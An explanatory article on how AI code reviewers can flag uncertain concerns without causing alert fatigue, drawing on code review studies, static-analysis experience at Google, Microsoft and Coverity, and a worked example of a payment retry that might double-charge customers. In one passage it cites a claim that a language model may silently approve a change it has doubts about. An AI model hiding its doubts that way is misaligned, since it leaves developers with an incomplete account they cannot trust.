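# How AI code reviewers can report uncertain concerns without causing alert fatigue

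## Code review, and what a reviewer's suspicion consists of

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of the product. For decades the reviewer was a colleague, but in 2026 an AI reviewer often comments on the change too. An AI reviewer is a language model, usually with tools to read and run code. It regularly has concerns that it can't prove. Developers stop reading its comments if it posts all of them, but real defects go unreported if it posts only what it can prove. Deciding what to do with the unproven concerns is hard, and it helps to know what an uncertain concern consists of.

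### How a comment reaches the author

A developer who wants to change a shared codebase normally edits a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Its main part is the *diff*, the lines that the change adds and removes. One or more reviewers, picked by the author or a tool, read the diff and comment on specific lines. The author replies, revises the change and sends it back, and this repeats until the reviewers accept the pull request or someone closes it.

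This procedure is lighter than the formal inspections it grew out of. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal review back to 1976, when Michael Fagan described inspections with fixed roles, a meeting and a follow-up to verify the repairs. Open-source projects, whose contributors could not meet, posted their changes to mailing lists instead. GitHub, a code-hosting site that opened in 2008, then made the pull request popular.

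Programs now review code alongside people. A *static analyser* searches code for defects by fixed rules, without running it; one rule might flag every variable that the program reads before giving it a value. Google added an analyser called FindBugs to its review process, and developers resolved more than 1,000 of the issues it flagged. An analyser can report only what somebody has written a rule for, whereas an AI reviewer can comment on whether a change matches its description, or on how two distant files interact. It can also be wrong in ways that no rule writer would have foreseen. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that comments on single lines and on the change in general, and looks for logic errors, slow code and security holes.

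An AI reviewer's comments can reach a pull request's author directly, through a bot that posts them, or through a human reviewer who runs a model privately and decides what to pass on. Both routes are common. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Of those who described their own use of AI in review, 46% had generated comments and posted a selection, 39% had edited comments before posting, and 23% had let the tool post its comments unchanged. A human reviewer who runs a model privately can discard a weak concern before the author sees it, while a bot's comments pass only through the filter its makers built.

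### More code than reviewers can read

The shortage of human attention has become much worse within a year. In September 2026, AI agents, which are models that write a whole change from a short instruction, drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same months. Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) reports these figures from GitHub's annual *Octoverse* (2026). GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall.

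Meta has published the clearest figures on how this affects reviewers. Adams and colleagues report that over one year, significant lines per change that a human put through grew by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month grew by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. If both averages held for the same changes, each developer would be producing about three times as much code for others to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting.

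Data from many firms shows a pattern similar to Meta's. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to estimate the effects of adopting coding agents. In their August version, pull requests rose by 23%, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. A November revision, with newer data and a somewhat different set of firms, puts the rise in pull requests at 35.7% and the rise in time from submission to approval at 56.1%, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. People already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews in that data, so a firm can't solve the problem just by hiring engineers, who don't yet know the code.

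The LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026 warrants more caution because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and gains from the impression that human reviewers are overwhelmed. For the report, 377 engineers and engineering leaders from Europe and the United States answered a survey. According to Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*, 45% called review capacity the biggest single bottleneck in delivering software, and 38% said review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said they had sped up. At least the direction of these results agrees with a survey by Newman and colleagues that had no such sponsor, in which 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began helping to write code and 22% said it had become easier.

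Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about review quality, 78% thought AI had improved their reviews. Yet people who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with reviews than people who didn't. This is weak evidence against the tools, since people may turn to them because they have a heavy load. It does suggest that the typical AI comment reaches someone who is already behind, and it takes up that person's time whether or not it is right. Among respondents who described how they respond to AI comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant, and in the LeadDev survey 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

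### Correct findings, false alarms and missed defects

A *finding* is one claim by a reviewer or analyser that something in the code is wrong. If the defect is real, the finding is a *true positive*; if not, it is a *false positive*, or false alarm. A real defect that the reviewer fails to report is a *false negative*. Two ratios summarise how a reviewer does:

- *Precision* is the share of posted findings that are correct: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
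- *Recall* is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).

Suppose a week's pull requests contain 20 real defects, and an AI reviewer posts 40 findings, 12 of them correct. Its precision is 12/40, or 30%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. Its makers then raise the threshold for posting, and it posts only 10 findings, 8 of them correct. Precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 40%. Developers see 26 fewer false alarms, but four more real defects go unreported.

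Recall is harder to measure than precision, because nobody has a full list of the defects in a body of code. Measuring precision only requires someone to judge each finding, although people disagree about what to count as a false positive. Some studies of analysers use the *effective false positive*, a finding the developer doesn't act on, whether or not it was correct.

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention to warnings among people who receive too many useless ones. It differs from general tiredness, which is what 56% of respondents described when they told Newman and colleagues that code review drained them more than before. They were describing the whole load of reviewing, most of which has nothing to do with false alarms. Only 4% said they mostly ignored AI comments. That is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and people can start paying less attention to a tool well before they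 would say they ignore it. Developers who have learned to skim an AI reviewer's false alarms may skim its correct findings too.

### Severity, confidence and justification

Precision and recall give every defect the same weight. The four extra defects missed in the example above could be spelling mistakes or bugs that lose customers' money, and the ratios would be the same. A reviewer could even reach 100% precision by reporting only spelling mistakes. This is a practical concern. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help found more low-severity issues but no additional serious ones.

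Judging a finding means assessing three separate properties. *Severity* is how much harm the defect would do if it were real. *Confidence* is how likely the reviewer thinks the finding is to be correct. *Justification* is the evidence the reviewer can show, such as a line of code, a sequence of calls that leads to the failure, or a failing test. A very common comment, "This could potentially cause issues," does not separate them, so the programmer cannot tell whether "could potentially" means that the harm would be small, that the reviewer has doubts, or that the reviewer never looked.

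They vary independently, as a few small cases make plain.

A concern can be serious but uncertain. Suppose a change deletes the line `require_admin(user)` from a function that exports every customer's records. If nothing else checks the user's rights, anyone with an account can now download all the records. But many projects check rights once for all administrative pages, before any such function runs, and the author may have deleted the line because it had become redundant. A reviewer who sees the deletion may therefore still have good reason to think the change is harmless.

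A reviewer's concern can be certain but trivial. For example, a change adds `log("Payment recieved")`. The misspelling is clear from the line itself, but only developers will read the message, and nothing breaks.

Some concerns are plausible but have no evidence behind them. For example, a change adds `orders.sort()` to the page that lists a customer's past orders, and the reviewer comments that this may be slow for large accounts. It might be, since sorting takes longer as lists grow. But the reviewer hasn't checked how many orders the largest account has or timed the page, so the same comment could be made about any sort in any program.

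Confidence and justification are the easiest pair to confuse, because evidence normally raises confidence. But an engineer who remembers last year's outage may be 90% sure that a change will cause another, with only that memory to offer the author as evidence. From a trusted colleague, that can be enough. When an AI reviewer labels a comment "90% confident", the number is only as good as the reviewer's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often such findings prove correct. The author cannot judge that from one comment. If the comment includes a failing test, the author can run it at once, regardless of who wrote it.

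From here on, a *suspicion* means a finding with some evidence behind it, but not enough to show that the defect is real. The deleted rights check raises a suspicion, but the remark about sorting doesn't count as one, at least until somebody looks up the size of an account.

### A payment that might go through twice

One suspicion will serve as the running example. An online shop charges customers by sending a request to a payment service. Now and then the service takes too long to answer, the request times out and the order fails. A developer opens a pull request to fix this by trying again:

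```diff
- charge(customer, amount)
+ retry(lambda: charge(customer, amount), attempts=3, on=Timeout)
```

The new line makes the same call as before, but retries it if it times out, up to three attempts in total.

A timeout means only that no answer came in time. If the request never arrived, trying again is right. But if the payment service took the money and its answer got lost on the way back, the second attempt charges the customer again, unless the service recognises the request as a duplicate and discards it. Many payment services can do this if the caller attaches an identifier to each payment. When the service receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result without taking more money. The diff shows no identifier. The `charge` function might add one internally, but if it makes a new one at every call, the two attempts will look like separate payments. The service might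 also detect duplicates by other means, such as the same customer and amount within a minute.

The AI reviewer suspects that the shop could charge a customer twice. It can't check this because it can read the shop's repository but not the separate one that contains the payment service's code.

The severity is high because customers lose money, the shop has to refund them, and some of them will not come back. The reviewer's confidence depends almost entirely on code it cannot see. If it estimates that seven in ten such services would discard the duplicate, its confidence in the finding is about 30%. That figure has no bearing on how bad a double charge would be, so a single label of "medium" would not convey either the severity or the confidence. To justify the finding, the reviewer can show the line that repeats the call after a timeout, explain how a lost response leads to a second charge,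 and point out that no identifier appears in the diff. It cannot show what the payment service does with a second identical request, but the author of the change or anyone who works on the service may already know.

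## What human code reviews catch, and how human reviewers voice doubt

Human reviewers also have suspicions they can't prove. A colleague reading the payment change might notice the same risk of a double charge and know just as little about the payment service. Studies of human review show that few comments concern serious defects, and they give some idea of how reviewers phrase their doubts.

### What reviewers comment on

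Bird and Bacchelli (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that most of the comments were style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent.

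Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found that about 75% of the defects reviewers caught were evolvability defects, also called maintainability defects. These make code harder to understand or change, or break a coding standard. The rest were functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering-design software, where reviewers found 388 defects, and the two researchers also analysed 23 reviews by students, who found 371. Defects that Mäntylä couldn't classify, and couldn't ask the code's author about, were counted as functional, which if anything inflates the functional share. But the programmers had tested their code before the review, which had already removed some functional defects.

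A review comment doesn't always lead to a change, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, compared the code that developers submitted with the code that reviewers accepted. Among more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that reviewed every change, ConQAT (a tool for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (a molecular simulator). They classified more than 1,400 changes made during review. Maintainability changes made up 69% of the total in GROMACS, and 75% and 81% in two samples from ConQAT. About a fifth of all changes were edits to comments inside the code.

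The functional share is even lower when researchers count comments. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability. Czerwonka's slides credit the classification behind these figures to *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), so the two papers are not separate evidence on this point. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted defects and Beller and colleagues counted changes, while comments also include questions, praise and discussion, which probably explains why the 15% figure is lower than 25%.

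*What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023) reports a similar result for an open-source community. Of the 1,828 comments studied, 240 (13%) concerned functional problems of any kind, according to the counts reprinted in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Only 12 comments (0.65%) concerned functionality that was missing or wrong and often needed a larger repair. That last figure excludes logic errors, bad input checks and several other kinds of functional problem, although people sometimes quote it as the share of all functional defects.

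This scheme has no security category. Comments about cleaning up data that users send in, a common defence against attacks, fall under input validation, which makes up only 4.9% of the comments. Comments on unsafe user data are therefore uncommon, but the counts don't give a total for security because other security problems, such as the deleted rights check described earlier, would fall under other categories.

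Serious defects are therefore rare among review comments. If a team's reviewers write 200 comments in a week, about 30 will point to a possible defect, and fewer to one that should hold up the merge. The other comments can still be useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing. Adding functionality to the less well-structured program took 28% longer, and fixing errors in it took 36% longer.

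### Whether review exists to find defects

In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call finding defects the reviewer's core goal. The company they worked with blamed inadequate reviews for 30% of its severe incidents in 2022, each of which cost more than $350,000. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of research published from 2013 to 2025, cites evidence that unreviewed changes are twice as likely as reviewed ones to introduce defects. There are also older estimates of how many defects reviews catch. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing, and Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of defects.

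These numbers and Microsoft's 15% can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose reviewers leave 200 comments on code that contains 50 functional defects, and 30 of those comments each point to a different defect. Then 15% of the comments are about defects, but the reviewers have caught 60% of the defects. A small share of the comments could therefore account for much of the value of review.

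The high figures also have weaknesses. Fagan's formal inspections had trained moderators and checklists, which pull request reviews usually lack. Changes that skip review may also differ from reviewed ones in other ways, such as being written in a hurry. The blog Entropic Thoughts, which argues that reviews do find bugs, cites a rate of about one defect per ten minutes of reviewing, but only during the first hour of the day and only if the reviewer reads fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes.

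Reviewers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, missed many bugs. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 reviews of changes that went into Mozilla's main codebase in 2013. For each later bug fix, the researchers found the earlier change that had last touched the lines the fix removed, and blamed that change for the bug if it predated the bug report. By this measure, 15,188 of the reviews (54%) had approved a change that introduced a bug. The share was almost the same in each of Mozilla's three largest modules.

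The 54% is probably too high. Mozilla's tracker mixes feature requests with bug reports, so the researchers treated every change as a bug fix, and a line that someone replaced to add a feature could count as a bug. Earlier studies of Mozilla put the share of changes that introduced bugs at 30% and 42%. Even at 30%, a reviewer's approval would be weak evidence that a change is free of defects. None of these figures measures the reviewers' recall, because the data leaves out defects that reviewers caught before the merge.

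Reviewers at Mozilla were more likely to miss a bug if they had many reviews waiting, had done fewer reviews before, or were reviewing a large change. They were less likely to miss one when more developers joined the discussion. The statistical models accounted for only 12% to 17% of the variation. Still, the link with waiting reviews is worrying because some groups at Meta now have thousands of changes in the queue.

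People review code mainly to find defects, and finding them may account for most of what they gain from review. But reviewers' comments are mostly about other things, and reviewers don't find defects reliably.

### Which comments authors find useful

Bosu and colleagues asked seven Microsoft developers to rate 145 comments on their own changes. The developers rated almost 69% of them useful or somewhat useful. They gave the top rating to most comments that identified functional defects. They also valued comments about situations they hadn't considered in which their code might fail, and the payment suspicion would be a comment of this kind. They rated most nits (remarks on minor matters such as indentation or typos) somewhat useful. Most of the comments they found useless were false alarms or fell outside the standard categories, such as praise and questions the reviewer asked only to understand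 the code.

Turzo and Bosu asked developers to rate how useful they found different kinds of review comments, on a scale where 5 means very useful. The table shows some of these ratings and how often each kind of comment occurred.

| Kind of comment | Share of 1,828 comments | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality missing or wrong | 0.7% | 4.38 |
| Mistakes in checking input | 4.9% | 4.16 |
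| Logic errors | 3.1% | 4.11 |
| Mistakes in using other parts of the software | 1.6% | 4.10 |
| A different algorithm or data structure | 11.0% | 4.00 |
| Questions about design or implementation | 15.0% | 3.99 |
| Naming | 4.2% | 3.43 |
| Praise | 4.5% | 3.03 |
| Layout of the code | 4.0% | 2.92 |
| False alarms | 8.6% | not rated |

The four kinds that developers rated highest make up only about a tenth of the comments.

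Reviewers who know the code write useful comments much more often. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never reviewed that part of the code before. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. The share of useful comments also falls for large changes, but noticeably only from about 20 changed files. If AI reviewers resemble human ones in how familiarity affects their comments, a model that sees only the diff is like a first-time reviewer.

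Beller and colleagues found no such effect in ConQAT, where who reviewed a change made no significant difference to how many changes the author then made. The team's developers attributed this to their long collaboration, more than eight years for some of them, so perhaps no reviewer there was a newcomer. Beller and colleagues also measured the share of review suggestions that led to a change. This is close to what makers of AI reviewers call the *acted-on rate*, the share of comments followed by a code change that addresses them. The share was 91% and 93% in the ConQAT samples but 65% in GROMACS, so an AI reviewer's acted-on rate is hard to interpret without a human figure from the same project.

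Such measures also undervalue some comments. To go beyond their 145 ratings, Bosu and colleagues trained a program to recognise useful comments and ran it on about 1.5 million review comments. One of its main signals was whether the author later changed the lines near the comment. But a reviewer may be right to ask whether a retry is safe, even if the author replies that the payment service discards duplicates and leaves the code unchanged.

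### Doubt in the form of a question

Reviewers often lack facts, and Kamalı and colleagues describe understanding the reasons for a change and its context as reviewers' main challenge. Some comments express this confusion, and Nguyen and colleagues mention a model that Ebert and colleagues trained to identify them. Questions made up 15% of the comments in Turzo and Bosu's sample, more than all the comments on functional problems combined. That category covers questions about why the author chose a design or wrote the code in a certain way. A suspicion phrased as a question may instead have been counted under the defect it hinted at, so these counts don't show how many suspicions reviewers raised.

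Developers disagree about how useful reviewers' questions are. Developers interviewed by Bosu and colleagues saw no use in a question that served only the reviewer's understanding, while those who answered Turzo and Bosu's survey rated questions almost as highly as suggestions for a better algorithm. The methods may explain part of the difference, since the interviewees were judging particular comments on their own code. The interviewees also saw some value in questions that made them think of a clearer way to write the code. Questions seem to be useful when the answer could lead to a change.

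A reviewer could ask three questions about the payment change. The answer to "Why do we retry here?" is probably already in the pull request's description. "Could this cause problems?" expresses doubt but gives the author nothing to check. "Is this safe if the payment service charged the customer but its response was lost?" is much better because it specifies the condition under which the defect would be real.

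The reviewer who asks the third question has already checked what the diff can show, but does not know what the payment service does with a repeated request. Finding out might take the reviewer an afternoon, whereas the author may already know or know whom to ask, so the question passes that check to the author.

Asking a question also lets the reviewer show how uncertain they are. A reviewer with 30% confidence in the defect would be wrong seven times out of ten if they wrote "This charges customers twice", but a question makes no claim that could prove false. If the author replies that the service recognises duplicates, the exchange has taken a few minutes. If it doesn't, the team has found a serious defect that the reviewer could not prove. If the author doesn't know, the team has at least learned that the change rests on an assumption nobody has checked.

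Answering a question takes the author time even when the code is fine, so a reviewer who asks one about every line is no better than one who raises false alarms. Polite wording can also hide how serious a concern is. If a reviewer asks about double charges, the author may mistake the question for curiosity, answer from memory, and merge the change. Rank may affect the wording too. Czerwonka and colleagues observe that people's standing in a team influences the outcome of reviews, and that reviewers can feel under scrutiny as much as authors do. A junior developer may phrase a concern as a question when an equally confident senior developer would state it.

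The method also depends on the author having the missing fact or knowing where to look for it. That was a reasonable assumption when authors wrote their own code. But AI agents now draft more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, and the developer who submits one may never have thought about what happens when an answer gets lost.

Mozilla's reviewers could also redirect a change to someone better placed to judge it if they felt unable to give a timely, expert review. Monperrus writes that a human who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while a language model may silently approve it. The contrast is plausible, but Monperrus gives no data on how often humans speak up. Review records can't show this either, because they look the same whether a reviewer noticed nothing or had a doubt and didn't mention it.

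### Why past comments are a poor standard for AI reviewers

Some benchmarks test an AI reviewer by giving it old code changes and checking whether its comments match what the human reviewers wrote. Most human comments concern maintainability, so a model could match a large share of them without finding any serious defects.

Human reviewers also raise false alarms. Turzo and Bosu's sample has 158 of them, in addition to the 240 comments on functional problems. If all the false alarms had been about functional problems, the reviewers' precision on those problems would be 60%. Some were probably about other things, so the real figure is probably higher. In an older study of 130 inspection sessions, cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius, 22% of the findings were false alarms.

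The larger difficulty is that such a test treats a correct finding as an error if no human happened to make it, and humans are inconsistent about what they mention. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had AI agents study 4,176 comments and review summaries by twelve reviewers on one team and turn the recurring themes into 57 checks. The agents then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests and found roughly 700 issues, 71% of which no human or bot had raised during review. In 65 cases, someone had flagged a problem in one pull request but let the same problem through in another.

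Cate's next step suggests that an AI reviewer shouldn't report everything the humans missed. The agents could trace 345 of the missed issues forward in time, and a later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code in the same pull requests. So most of the misses caused no visible harm, at least in the two to 42 days of follow-up. The data come from a single team, and AI agents did both the checking and the tracing. Still, they show that a reviewer can correctly identify a rule the team follows but misjudge whether a breach of it is worth anyone's time.

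Lu and colleagues tested AI reviewers against faults that had cost their company money, rather than against human comments. They traced each fault to the change that introduced it and checked whether an AI reviewer would have caught it there. Four older models built for code review tasks found at most 2.2% of the faults. These models were also weaker than today's, so their type of training is not the only possible reason for the low result.

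## Why developers stop reading warnings

Static analysers have produced doubtful findings for decades, and developers have ignored many of them. False alarms are one reason, but developers also ignore correct warnings, sometimes because they don't understand them and sometimes because the defect isn't worth fixing.

### What developers object to besides false alarms

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers and watched most of them use an analyser. All 20 thought the tools were useful, but 19 said that many tools don't adequately explain what the problem is, why it matters and what to do instead. Seventeen had trouble adjusting the tools to their needs, 15 complained about how the tools fitted into their work, and 14 disliked aspects of the output, such as false positives and the large number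 of warnings. Some said they would mind false positives less if the tools presented their results better.

One interviewee got a warning about how his code signalled an error, but the tool's explanations didn't help him understand why that was bad or what to write instead. The most common difficulty was the lack of a good suggested fix, although a few interviewees were sceptical of automatic fixes. One had had to correct code by hand after an automated change, and another worried that a fix might alter what his code did. Another interviewee wanted to record more precise judgements than "ignore", such as that a warning is harmless now but could matter under certain conditions. Such a note would suit the payment change, which may be safe only while the shop keeps its current payment service.

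Sixteen of the 20 participants worked at one large company, and all had used analysers before. For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 answered. When these developers ranked what made analysers hard to use, unsuitable default checks came first, followed by bad warning messages, too many false positives, slowness and missing fixes. An unsuitable check can still be accurate. For example, developers complained about warnings on spelling mistakes in comments. Missed defects ranked 14th of 15 problems, perhaps because developers don't see the defects that a tool misses.

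*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviews 89 papers on security analysers. More than two-thirds mentioned false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output. This count shows how often researchers mention the problem, which may differ from how much it bothers developers. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites research in which developers also often ignored warnings that were hard to understand, came at the wrong point in their work or gave them nothing to act on.

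Some of the Microsoft developers also wanted an analyser to give the same results every time, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether they had fixed a problem. For the same reason, Coverity, a company that sold a static analyser, banned randomness from its tool and tried to keep changes in the findings below 5% with each new version. AI reviewers are at a disadvantage here because a language model may comment differently on the same code each time it runs.

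### Google's three attempts to use FindBugs

FindBugs found problems worth fixing at Google, as the 1,000 or more resolved issues mentioned earlier show. But *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google tried three times to make the tool part of its developers' routine and failed each time.

In 2006, a team began running FindBugs every night over all of Google's code and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the results. They had to leave their usual work to visit the dashboard, and separating new problems from old ones distracted them.

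The team then sorted the new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 FindBugs warnings during a "Fixit" week devoted to them. They filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%) of the warnings they reviewed, but engineers fixed only 640 (16% of those reviewed). At least 1,106 of the warnings with bug reports therefore went unfixed. Sorting warnings by hand also took too much work to continue at Google's scale.

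For the third attempt, the team posted FindBugs results as comments in code review. Developers could hide false positives and filter the comments by FindBugs's confidence rating. The system was meant to show only new warnings but sometimes showed old ones as new. When Google replaced its review tool in 2011, it dropped the system, partly because developers had lost confidence in the results. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper about the analysis platform that Google built next, reports that by 2014 only 35 developers used FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

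The other reason for dropping the comments was that personal filters gave people different views of the same change. Developers at Google abandoned a tool after discovering that their teammates were adding code with the same warnings they had been fixing. An AI reviewer with a personal confidence filter could cause a similar problem. If the developer who wrote the payment change hides comments below 50% confidence and the human reviewer doesn't, only the reviewer will see the concern about double charges, and may assume that the developer has considered it.

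This experience seems to conflict with what Johnson and colleagues' interviewees wanted, which was customisation. Google compromised by letting whole projects choose some of their checks while taking most of the choice away from individuals. It also removed severity ratings from the results.

### Correct warnings that nobody needs

The Fixit week confirmed that many FindBugs warnings pointed to actual bugs, but a large share of those bugs weren't important enough to fix. Suppose an analyser correctly warns that a program will crash at startup if its settings file is empty. But the installer always fills in the file, nobody edits it by hand, and a crash at startup would lose no data. Fixing the bug would mean changing working code, getting the change reviewed and testing it again, and the change might introduce a new bug. A developer is probably right to leave the code alone. For that developer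 the warning was noise, because reading it took time and changed nothing.

*Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) sorted FindBugs warnings into false positives, trivial bugs and serious bugs instead of only right and wrong.

The value of a correct warning also depends on how long the code has been in use. Google surveyed developers who had run into an error while compiling their code and developers who had received a fix for the same problem in merged code. The first group considered 74% of the errors real problems, while the second considered only 21% real. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this difference to testing and review, which have usually caught the serious errors by the time code is merged, so those that remain tend to be harmless. Developers also remember their new code better and can judge warnings about it faster.

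Most analyser warnings never lead to a repair. Kim and Ernst (2007), in *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?*, followed the warnings of three analysers in three programs for one to four years, and bug fixes removed only 6% to 9% of them. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) collected 1,889 warnings that developers had acted on in 500 popular C projects and 39,052 that it counted as false alarms, so developers had acted on about 5% of the total.

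The other 90% or more of warnings were not necessarily wrong. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) counts any warning that developers persistently leave alone as non-actionable, whatever their reason, and acknowledges that some developers may not have known about the warnings. A code change doesn't prove that a warning was right either, so *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* tries to identify the acted-on warnings that probably concern real bugs.

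Ignored warnings can also make a tool look worse over time. *False positives over time* (Chou, 2005) points out that developers fix real defects but leave false positives in the code, so the false positives accumulate. Suppose an analyser lists 100 warnings, 60 of them correct, and the team fixes 50 of the real defects. The list now has 50 warnings, only 10 of them correct. Precision has fallen from 60% to 20%, although the analyser hasn't changed. An AI reviewer that comments only on new changes avoids most of this problem, unless it repeats rejected comments every time the author revises the pull request.

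### The effective false positive

Google's analyser teams concluded that developers decide what counts as a false positive. The 2018 article uses the term *effective false positive* for any finding on which developers "did not take positive action" once they had seen it. The definition depends on what the developer does, so it can disagree with a judgement of whether the finding was correct:

| | Developer acts on it | Developer takes no action |
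|---|---|---|
| **Finding is correct** | Not an effective false positive | Effective false positive |
| **Finding is wrong** | Not an effective false positive | Effective false positive |

When an analyser reports a bug that doesn't exist, but the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read, Google doesn't count the report as an effective false positive. Google does count a report of a real fault if the developer doesn't understand it and therefore ignores it.

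*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a correct warning that developers misunderstood. In 2014, Google added a check for calls to a function that inserts values into text. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, but developers familiar with similar functions also used others, such as the one for numbers. The check correctly warned them that they had passed too many values. They counted as many placeholders as values and concluded that the check was wrong. About once a week, someone filed a bug report against it. The reports stopped after the team changed the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`. According to the *Tricorder* paper, 75% of the bug reports for another analyser came from misreadings of its messages.

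The same could happen to the suspected payment bug. If the AI reviewer writes that the retry "violates at-most-once semantics", a developer who doesn't know the phrase may dismiss a correct finding. Almost any developer would understand a comment that describes the same defect as "a customer could pay twice if the payment service's response gets lost".

The measure makes sense for someone who runs an analyser, because a warning that nobody acts on has fixed nothing. But it doesn't show why a warning failed. It counts a wrong finding, a trivial one and a badly worded serious one the same, although the first needs a better check, the second should be left out and the third needs only a clearer message. Like the acted-on rate, it may also not count a suspicion as useful if the author checks it and finds it harmless.

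### The 10% limit

Google allows a check to comment in code review only if fewer than 10% of its findings are effective false positives. Checks that stop code from compiling must not produce any. Google later estimated the rate for each review check from feedback buttons next to its comments.

Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author initially chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers and matches the limits for similar systems at other companies. As a rough comparison, 90% of developers in the Microsoft survey would accept an analyser if up to 5% of its warnings were false, 47% if up to 15% were, and only 24% if up to 20% were. Christakis and Bird nevertheless advise designers to aim for no more than 15% to 20%, which by their own figures would satisfy fewer than half of developers. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established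 checks.

These figures make 10% look reasonable, but none of them comes from an experiment that varied the rate and measured when developers stopped reading. They also measure different things, since the Microsoft developers were asked about false warnings, while Google's limit also counts correct warnings that developers ignore. Google's limit is therefore stricter than a 10% limit on false warnings alone.

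An AI reviewer could hardly raise its concern about duplicate payments if every comment had to meet Google's limit, because it estimates a 70% chance that the payment service discards duplicates. The author might still add an identifier to each payment as an easy precaution, and then the comment wouldn't be an effective false positive even if the service was already safe. The chance that the author acts may therefore be well above 30%, but it is unlikely to reach the 90% that the limit requires.

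Google's limit also applies to each check separately. A check is a fixed rule that runs on thousands of changes, so Google can see how often developers act on it. An AI reviewer may never repeat a comment exactly, so its makers have to group similar comments before they can calculate that rate.

### How early mistakes cost a tool its credibility

Coverity's engineers watched many potential customers try their analyser for the first time and found that false-positive rates above 30% easily caused problems. People began to ignore the tool and overlooked real bugs among the false reports. Their distrust also led them to dismiss complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further.

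The order of the reports mattered too, because people tended to dismiss the whole tool if the first few were wrong (the engineers guessed three). An obviously foolish mistake did extra damage because colleagues who opposed buying the tool could make fun of it. These are impressions from sales visits, not measurements, and the engineers had a commercial reason to care about how new users reacted. Still, an AI reviewer also gets new users whenever another team turns it on, so it may be wise to have it post only its strongest findings at first.

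A correct report could cause the same loss of trust if developers didn't understand it. Coverity's tool once warned that a program used memory after freeing it, which can corrupt data. The programmer replied that this was fine because nothing had claimed the memory in between. Coverity's engineers found such arguments hard to win, and they lost sales by arguing. They dropped some kinds of analysis because users couldn't understand the results. For years they didn't report concurrency errors, even though these weren't especially hard to find.

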